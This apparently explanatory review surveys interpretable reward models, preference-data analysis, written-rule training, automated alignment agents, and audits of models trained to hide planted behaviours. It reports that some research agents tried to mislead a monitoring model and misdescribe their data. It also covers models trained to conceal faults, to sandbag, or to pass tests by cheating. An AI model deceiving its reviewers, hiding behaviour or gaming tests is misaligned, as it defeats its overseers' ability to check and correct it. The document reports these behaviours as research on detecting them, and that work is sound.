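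Labelling every pair on ten concepts is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues mainly studied which labels to collect first. The model's concept scores became accurate sooner when they chose the labels that should most reduce its uncertainty than when they chose labels at random. The model predicted overall preferences about equally well either way. The experiments don't compare the concept model with an ordinary reward model, so they don't measure how much accuracy an engineer would lose by using a model with ten named concepts.

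A less strict design keeps the opaque text model and adds a few readable measurements to it. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) used four: the answer's length, whether it is a refusal, how toxic it is, and how closely its meaning matches the prompt. They report results as AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, text models alone stayed below 0.74, and the best combined model reached 0.84. That is a large gain from measurements that a text model could mostly have inferred from the text, so another team should try to replicate it.

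The combined reward has one part for the text, one for the four measurements, and one for interactions between the two. Setting the weight for length to zero in the second part would not stop the model from rewarding length, because the text model still receives the whole answer and can respond to its length. Oprea and Bâra also found that the four measurements had weak effects separately and mattered mostly through the interactions, which are the hardest part to interpret.

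### Features that get their names afterwards

With a sparse autoencoder, developers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put one inside a reward model called SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, taken at the last token of each sentence in a large collection of web text. They expected this token to reflect the sentence's overall meaning better than a token in the middle. They then removed the layers above the middle layer, froze the autoencoder and gave each of its features one weight. Finally, they trained the lower layers and the weights on ordinary preference pairs, using the error described earlier.

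The reward is again a weighted sum, but with far more parts. The autoencoder in the larger version has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active for any one answer. An engineer can list the features that raised or lowered a score, but a complete explanation might involve checking 192 feature names.

GPT-4o names each feature by describing what the passages that activate it have in common. Some of the published names fit well. The passages for "Harmful actions and advice", which has a negative weight, are about stealing card details, deleting evidence and suicide. Others, such as "Ethical considerations", fit less well. One of that feature's three sample passages is a polite offer to answer further questions. The feature has a positive weight, so it could partly be rewarding polite endings, and an engineer who increased the weight to get more ethical answers might just get more polite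 ones.

To test whether the features could control the reward, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else. Changing one weight cannot affect an answer in which that feature is inactive, so the test shows that the feature is active mainly where it should be. The team did not train a language model with the edited reward, which would have shown whether its behaviour changed as an engineer expected.

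SARM did not lose accuracy overall. The table compares it with Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model, on parts of RewardBench 2, a standard test.

| Part of the test | SARM-4B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Factuality | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| Questions with several equally good answers | 79.6 | 71.7 |

Most of SARM's lead comes from the last row. SARM was slightly worse on factuality and safety, the two parts that matter most for questions about medicines. Two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. When the team replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score dropped from 73.6 to 68.4. The autoencoder's features therefore help the model predict preferences, whether or not GPT-4o named them correctly.

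*SparseRM* (2025) takes its feature names from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features of this kind. For a model trained to prefer truthful answers, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement is correct, as an engineer would hope. Others among the ten had names such as "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

The main experiments on SARM and on the concept model show that the rewards are accurate and that a person or GPT-4o can name their parts, but they don't involve engineers. A more useful test would be to give engineers a reward model with a known fault, such as a bias toward long answers, and see whether those who have the named features find and fix it sooner than those who have only the score.

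### Reading the preference data

An engineer can also look for the fault in the comparisons themselves before training anything. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this and applied it to seven public datasets. The method converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder with only 32 features rewrites the difference so that about four features are active for each pair. GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the answers differ.

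Unlike the names in SARM, these descriptions are tested. A second model receives each description, reads 300 other pairs of answers and marks which answer in each pair has more of the described quality. If its marks don't correlate with the feature, the researchers drop the feature. For the remaining features, they estimate how much the quality changes an answer's chance of winning when the two answers are equally long.

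| Dataset | Quality of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the one they prefer. Its voters strongly disliked refusals, while the HH-RLHF annotators preferred refusals to answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Companies often mix datasets like these, and an engineer who did so would reward and penalise some of the same refusals. She could use this table as a starting point for investigating the dog owner's complaint.

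Movva and colleagues used the anti-refusal feature to find harmful examples in the LMArena data and relabelled them. A reward model trained on the corrected data did 37% better on safety, with no loss in general performance. This is better evidence of usefulness than a list of plausible names, because the team acted on a feature and got the intended result. However, the team had also invented the method. They asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate 47 features that predicted preferences. The researchers found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful, but did not try to repair a model with them.

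The readable features capture only part of what people prefer. Their average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, so they achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. Some annotators wrote down their reasons, and 60% of those reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features. But 33% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random, which suggests that many of the feature names are broad enough to fit many different reasons.

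The method also leaves out accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, partly because the lists of numbers are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. For the two answers about ibuprofen, the method could show that annotators liked B's length and warmth, but not that they overlooked its mistake. The method also finds only correlations, so an engineer can't be sure that people chose an answer because of a feature. This matters less than it might seem, because a reward model can learn the correlation either way.

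Other researchers summarise the data in sentences. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) compress comparisons into a short list of principles, which can reveal annotators' biases. For the clinic, the list might include "prefer the more accurate answer" and "prefer the more thorough answer". These principles are easy to read, but they don't decide between A and B because the list gives them no weights. Findeis later co-wrote a critique of the approach, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a flat list of principles leaves too much unspecified to be used as a decision procedure. *Democratic ICAI* is designed to recover more of the reasoning by having several simulated personas debate each comparison before it extracts the principles.

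### Training from written rules

A company can also write the rules first and train the model to follow them, instead of extracting rules from people's choices. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles, called the constitution, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers using the principles, and Anthropic used these comparisons in place of many human ones to train a reward model. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict.

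OpenAI's rule-based rewards, also from 2024, add written rules to the weighted sum. Engineers break a rule into simple statements about an answer, and a language model judges how far each one is true. For the clinic, the statements might be "states a dose that would harm a person", "tells the owner to phone" and "lectures the owner". The method weights each statement and adds the total to the score from an ordinary reward model. If the main model learned to lecture people about medicines, an engineer could check whether the penalty for "lectures the owner" was too small. She could read every statement and weight in this part of the reward, but she could not read the ordinary reward model this way.

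Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published at the end of 2024, trains a model to reason about a policy that will not be in its prompt later. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps. A capable "teacher" model receives a prompt with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Engineers then delete the policy, leaving the prompt, reasoning and answer, and discard the examples that a reward model scores badly. They train a "student" model on the rest, and often train it further with a reward. The student should learn to recall the relevant rule and apply it, which saves the time needed to read a long policy with every message.

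This makes the policy less useful for finding faults. Unlike the clinic developer's edit to M2, an edit to a policy used in this way has no effect until the company retrains the model. Even then, an engineer can see from the text what the teacher read, but the student may have learned something different.

### Whether the model learned the rules

Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small student models with seven different teachers. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. A reader could not have predicted these differences from the policies, because each policy was written for a category of prompt, not for a particular teacher and student.

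The students' answers to the same prompt also varied. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had first drawn an unsafe answer drew safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers often contained the policy-style reasoning that the student had learned from its teacher, so this reasoning did not guarantee that the student would follow the policy.

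To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each student with the same model before training. The two models' activations at the end of an answer were more similar for unsafe answers than for safe ones, which suggests that the original behaviour persisted despite the new reasoning. When the researchers generated eight answers and kept the one least similar to the original model, successful attacks fell by between 28% and 35% on average across three tests. However, scores also fell, by about 8% on mathematics and about 11% on general knowledge.

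The student models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may learn a policy more completely. The same guardrail model helped filter the training examples and judge safety, so its errors may have biased the results. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that a published policy describes how a model trained on it behaves.

A written specification is more useful as a standard for testing. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, published in March 2026, Anthropic describes a search for categories of question, rather than single prompts, that reliably make a model depart from its intended character. The categories are expressed in ordinary language. The company's engineers would learn much more from a result such as "questions about animals that mention a human medicine" (an invented example) than from the dog owner's complaint alone, because they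 could write new questions of the same kind and check whether retraining had fixed the model's answers.

Such tests detect only the problems they are designed to detect. After a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment of that severity. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved.

### Fixes devised by AI

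Engineers who find a fault may not devise the repair themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains models to correct failures such as political bias, with little human involvement. A larger study in August 2026 raised the question of whether people can follow such work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to correct in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

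For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and shared the score. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not seen. Anthropic reports that on deception they closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

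The agents proposed 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning each one. Chen and colleagues therefore made each agent write a "mini-paper" before training began. It had to explain why the failure occurs and give the formula the training would minimise, the source of the data and all the settings. A monitoring model compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if a reader could not repeat the work from the description.

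One of the examples deals with sycophancy. The agent first has the model answer a question, then has a simulated user object. It pairs a reply that keeps to the original answer, *y*₁, with one that gives in, *y*₂, and trains the model to prefer the first. The method does without a reward model by using the model's own probabilities in the formula for comparisons:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*β* log[π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)] − *β* log[π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂)])

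Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and *β* sets how strongly the difference counts. The formula is standard, and the mini-paper explains plainly that it was chosen because earlier training rewarded agreement, so the new training has to make giving in less likely rather than only supply good examples to copy. An engineer who knows the field could follow this and explain it to a colleague.

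Most of the methods should be about as accessible, because the agents mainly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Anthropic says the agents refined this technique by adjusting the model's activations to steer it away from agreement while it wrote those answers, to make the training examples cleaner. An engineer can describe each of these steps, but the adjustment is a direction in the activations, and she would find it as hard to say what that direction represents as to interpret the weights of a probe.

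The study's main results don't measure whether readers of the mini-papers understood the fixes. The evidence that they could is that the mini-papers had a required format and a model checked that the text matched the code. The agents' methods also became more complex as a run went on, so the early methods are probably easier to explain than the winning ones.

The agent writes the mini-paper first, so it can't adapt its explanation to the result. This is a clear advantage over guardrail rationales, which may be written after the decision. But the explanation is only a prediction. If the sycophancy score improves, the stated mechanism may be responsible, or the model may have become more stubborn. A mini-paper also can't reveal a method's side effects in advance. The winning methods lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed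 the check on general abilities because its tests were too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

An agent can also tailor what it writes to its reviewer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and eight of those involved attempts to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. In another case, an agent planned to emphasize in its description that its training data were generic, when they imitated a test. The researchers discovered this because the agents stated it explicitly in their chains of thought.

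After an earlier experiment, Anthropic concluded in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that its staff could still interpret what such agents had done and why. It warned that later methods might become an "alien science" that people can't verify. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research by honest agents could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, especially on problems with no clear measure of success. A readable mini-paper would offer little protection, because the error would still look right to anyone reading it.

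Engineers could learn more by using the mini-papers to make predictions. For the sycophancy method, an engineer might predict that the trained model will still change its answer when a user gives a good argument, and that the benefit will disappear if the pairs no longer include replies that give in. Each training run takes about half an hour, so she could test both predictions the same day.

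## Auditing a trained model with and without access to its internals

The agents that corrected sycophancy knew which fault to look for. An audit has to find unintended behaviour that training produced and nobody has identified yet, whether or not a user has complained.

A complaint can still be a useful place to start an audit. With the guardrail off, the clinic's assistant refuses to say how much ibuprofen is dangerous for a 12 kg dog. The model may be cautious about all medicine doses, or training may have taught it to withhold information whenever an animal could be harmed. In the second case, it would also refuse to tell a farmer how to poison rats, and the clinic would never find out. An auditor has to think of this second explanation before she can test it, though the test takes only a few minutes.

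An auditor's tools fall into two groups. Black-box tools send text to the model and read its replies. White-box tools read or change the model's activations, which requires a copy of its parameters. Usually only the company that made a commercial model has a copy.

### What each tool returns

A black-box tool returns transcripts. The auditor can talk to the model, write the first words of its answer and let it continue, have it write a message as if it were the user, or give it plain text to extend. Models learn to withhold information mainly in their replies as an assistant, so the other formats may reveal things that a reply would not.

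White-box tools return several kinds of output:

| Tool | What it does | What the auditor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites activations as a few active features | A list of feature names |
| Logit lens | Applies the model's final, word-choosing step to an earlier layer | The words the model was leaning towards at that layer |
| Activation oracle | Feeds the activations to a second language model trained to answer questions about them | A description in sentences |
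| Steering | Adds a fixed direction to the activations while the model writes | A changed answer beside the normal one |

Steering uses simple arithmetic. To steer a model towards honesty, an engineer records its activations at the end of an honest answer and at the end of a deceptive one, and subtracts the second from the first to get a direction **v**. While the model answers a new question, she replaces its activations **h** at one layer with

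**h**′ = **h** + *α***v**

where *α* sets the strength. If *α* is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the answer stops making sense.

The auditor might see a feature named "animal suffering", the word "cruel" at a middle layer, or a steered answer that sounds less guarded. She would have to infer from outputs like these that the model withholds information about animals.

### AuditBench

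*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models in which the researchers had planted hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and withholding information from users who might harm animals.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for each behaviour. One learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. The other learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which an AI model had behaved that way. Many of the models described their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the team also trained them to conceal it. The milder method trained them on replies rewritten to remove any admission. The stronger method also trained them away from the original admissions. Combining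 the two training methods with the two concealment methods gave four versions of each behaviour. After the stronger concealment training, they report, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 2% of test prompts, compared with about 51% before any concealment training.

The investigator was also an AI system, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always converse with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. This rule is generous, because a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten guesses was true. The team ran each configuration 16 times on each model.

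| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text to extend, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| Messages written as the user, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Answers with the first words supplied, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with prompts from the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
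| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use techniques that gave no benefit when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. The improvement came from the auxiliary model, which wrote up to 100 different prompts at a time and returned all the results together.

Most of that improvement came on the document-trained models, where the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after mild concealment training and 82.6% after strong. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so its rate on the conversation-trained models must have been only about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when given a document to continue. If a fault came from a badly designed reward, there might be no such documents for the model to reproduce, so the 58.0% rate could be a poor guide to the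 tool's performance on that fault.

The white-box tools helped on one group, the document-trained models with mild concealment, where the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. That average includes honesty steering, which was 11 points worse than conversation alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On conversation-trained models with mild concealment, the white-box average was within a point of conversation alone. With strong concealment, it was 3.5 points below conversation alone on the document-trained models and 3.8 points below on the conversation-trained models. On that last group, which was the hardest, no tool of either kind beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

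Some tools had a much larger effect on individual behaviours than on the average. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appears only when somebody discusses specific legislation. On the easiest version, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs using conversation alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, because features about AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15. For the animal behaviour, conversation alone was enough in 60 of 64 runs.

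### Why correct evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They gave a tool's output to a model that already knew the hidden behaviour and asked whether the output pointed towards it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's results, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could supply the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, so it learned nothing new.

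Some tools produced so many false leads that the investigator neglected better methods. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the investigator pursued. The investigator questioned the target about a third as often with Petri's summaries as without them. In half of the runs with summaries, it tested ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. It found the animal behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs. But Petri did help with models that defer to users who are wrong, raising success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs.

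In other cases the investigator saw good evidence but drew no useful conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. It is much easier to recognise evidence for a behaviour you already know about than to pick out that behaviour from everything a model might be doing wrong.

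Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools. An engineer might too, or might give up on a list of features even sooner. The sparse autoencoder in the experiment was already easier to read than a raw one because a language model had removed features about grammar and dropped places where the features had no common theme.

### Subjects and decisions

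White-box tools may also return information that is true but has little to do with a model's decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation and some to give none.

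GPT-5.1 saw ten of a target model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and wrote down the rule it thought the target was following. Another model then used that rule to predict the target's other decisions. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Extra information | Model gives no explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
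| The model's own words | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best attribution method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Like word highlighting, attribution estimates how much each part of the input pushed the decision one way or the other, but it calculates this from the network's internals. It was the only white-box method that reliably helped. Asking the model to explain itself worked at least as well as attribution when the explanation was correct.

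Zhong and colleagues then looked at what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the best attribution method's scores, but about 2% for the logit lens. The identity of the fact accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, so that tool mostly showed what the input was about. A feature named "dogs" would have the same weakness in the clinic's case, since it would be active on the ibuprofen question whatever had caused the refusal.

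The paper also proves a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information the tool's output carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the user already has from the examples and the model's own explanation. If *I* is 0.02 nats, even a perfect user can predict that decision at most 10 percentage points more accurately. If *I* is zero, she gains nothing, however accurate the output is.

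*Pando* tested tiny models with artificial rules, and the auditor could not choose which questions to ask. She was also given the list of ten facts at the start. A sparse autoencoder might do better when the auditor doesn't yet know which subject to investigate, as it did with AI regulation.

### Descriptions of activations

The strongest results for white-box tools since AuditBench come from methods that return sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under audit. The first copy, *D*, receives the activations at one token and writes a description. The second, *R*, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction:

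error = ‖**h** − *R*(*D*(**h**))‖²

The finished versions reproduced 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula does not reward a description for being true or even readable, so the team first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. This led the engineers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They could check this without the tool by searching the training data, where they found such examples.

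*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested the method on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes or avoiding advice to see a doctor. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the descriptions and in under 3% without them. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable gain. The descriptions helped on a hard task, but most runs still failed, and the auditor found no more of the individual habits than it did without them. The copy that writes the descriptions starts with the target's parameters, so the descriptions may partly reflect what it learned in the target's training rather than what is in the activations.

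The descriptions contain many false details. One wrongly attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a request for a poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. In one experiment, the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edit into a steering direction and applied it to the model. The model's answers shifted as predicted, which is good evidence that those descriptions reflected something the model used.

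The describing model may also just guess from the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, so they weren't just copying the text, although the describing model might have guessed the word from the hints. More training doesn't reliably fix the method's faults. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, but found that prolonged training made some of those results worse.

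In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small set of extra parameters on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that each model describes its own behaviour when asked. They then add the same parameters to a new model. On AuditBench this succeeded in 59% of runs, and they report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, which would reduce the lead to about one percentage point.

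On a copy of the reward-exploiting model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits, compared with two without it, but never the motive behind them. The activation descriptions had helped with the motive but not the habits, so an auditor might want to use both methods. The adapter also worked less well on behaviours that a model already had before the adapter was trained, with correct reports falling from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%. A company auditing its main model would often face this problem, because it has no earlier version without the fault.

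### Implanted behaviours

Almost all this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers implanted, because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. Such behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's parameters before and after the training that implants a behaviour, and finds the changes concentrated in a few directions. A habit learned gradually from millions of preference comparisons may be spread across more directions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the target model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

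An implanted behaviour can also be so weak that a failed audit may not reflect a flaw in the tool. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models using criteria fixed in advance. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Only seven passed. AuditBench's main results come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more than ordinary Llama did, but this is a less demanding test.

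In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models whose answers more readily revealed the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. These results may therefore overstate how well conversation would work on a model that had learned to conceal a fault thoroughly. Results from AuditBench's hardest group suggest that current white-box tools would not make up for that shortfall.

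### Audits by human teams

Human auditors have done better than the AI ones on at least one of these tasks. In 2025 Anthropic gave the original reward-exploiting model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI investigator. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

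Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to the agents' success. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the sparse autoencoder in that experiment was trained on the same data as the target model, including the documents that described the biases. The agents failed when they used an autoencoder trained on other data. The original autoencoder may have worked largely as another way to search for those documents, and an engineer with access to the data could search for them directly.

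A second exercise went worse for the human auditors. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do this reliably by talking to the models. Probes on the activations were more promising, but behaviours that the first team had added could cause errors in their results. A little extra training on one correct answer did restore the models' full performance. However, it sometimes improved the normal models too, so a better score after training did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

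## How engineers use explanations and documentation

Unlike auditors, whose whole job is to find faults, most engineers use explanation tools alongside other work. Researchers have studied this mainly by asking engineers about it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies, published up to August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies observed engineers at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

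Interviews can show what engineers find useful or confusing, but not whether a tool improved their decisions. The review slightly understates the experimental evidence because it excluded studies without industry participants, such as experiments on the general public.

### What engineers report

Engineers use these tools more than they used to. In studies before 2022, many engineers had never heard of the toolkits researchers showed them. In studies since 2023, engineers routinely use toolkits and often adapt them. Two common tools, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, as word highlighting does for a message.

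More than 100 of the studies report some version of the usual complaint, that the tools don't fit the product. Fairness toolkits, for instance, mostly deal with models that sort cases into categories, and engineers who build conversational assistants say these toolkits can't assess an inappropriate tone or emotional manipulation over a whole dialogue. The tools also focus on a model's outputs and neglect earlier stages such as labelling, where a fault may begin.

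Engineers may also lack the training to use a tool properly. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which many engineers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each meant, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention a lack of expertise, and more than 120 report that companies prioritize building and releasing products over this work.

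*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product owners who work on recommendations at nine news organisations. Daily operations usually came before explaining the system, though some teams had built visual tools that helped them discuss recommendations with the newsroom. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) covered 59 builders who all worked on transparency, and even they had little confidence in explanation tools. They focused more on accuracy and debugging than on helping the people whom a decision affects. Only 19 of the 52 who took the written survey finished it, so its percentages are weak evidence.

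Researchers rarely test explanations on users either. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explaining AI from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and disagreed with three. That error rate, about one in eight, is as large as the reported share of user studies, so the 11% figure suggests only that few papers included one.

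They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Four had run a user study. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were. Yet 26 found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. They may be right, but people who liked the methods were probably more willing to answer, and an explanation can feel helpful without being correct.

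### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied explanation tools for conventional machine learning models rather than language models. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company one of two explanation tools and a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

One tool displayed a generalised additive model, which is readable by design. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

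score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + *f*₃(hours worked) + …

Each *f* can be a complicated curve, but it depends on only one input, so an engineer can plot it and see exactly how the model uses age, for example. The other tool, SHAP, was applied to a model that nobody could read directly. SHAP divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

The researchers had built common faults into the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at age 38, and the charts showed a spike there.

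| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One job category under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| The same information entered as two inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| 1994 data used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to tell how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

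Participants noticed the four faults in the data on only 11 of 44 occasions, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. The last two problems were easier, perhaps because the researchers asked about them almost directly. Participants' confidence in understanding the charts averaged 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. One looked at the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted the tools because they were popular. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, popularity was also a common reason for choosing a method, more common than rigorous research.

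Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, giving each one tool at random. About half saw genuine charts. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important input appeared most important. The false charts lowered people's confidence in the model, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use or how many voiced a suspicion about it. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model more ready than not.

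People who used the transparent tool, an additive model, read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were false. The two tools explained different models, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. Every participant had an explanation tool, so the study shows that data scientists overlooked faults while using these tools, but not that they would have found more without them.

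### Whether a readable model helps people catch errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) compared people who could see inside a model with people who couldn't. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each input by a fixed weight and added up the results. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its calculation or only its answer. The researchers made all versions give the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between groups had to come from the presentation.

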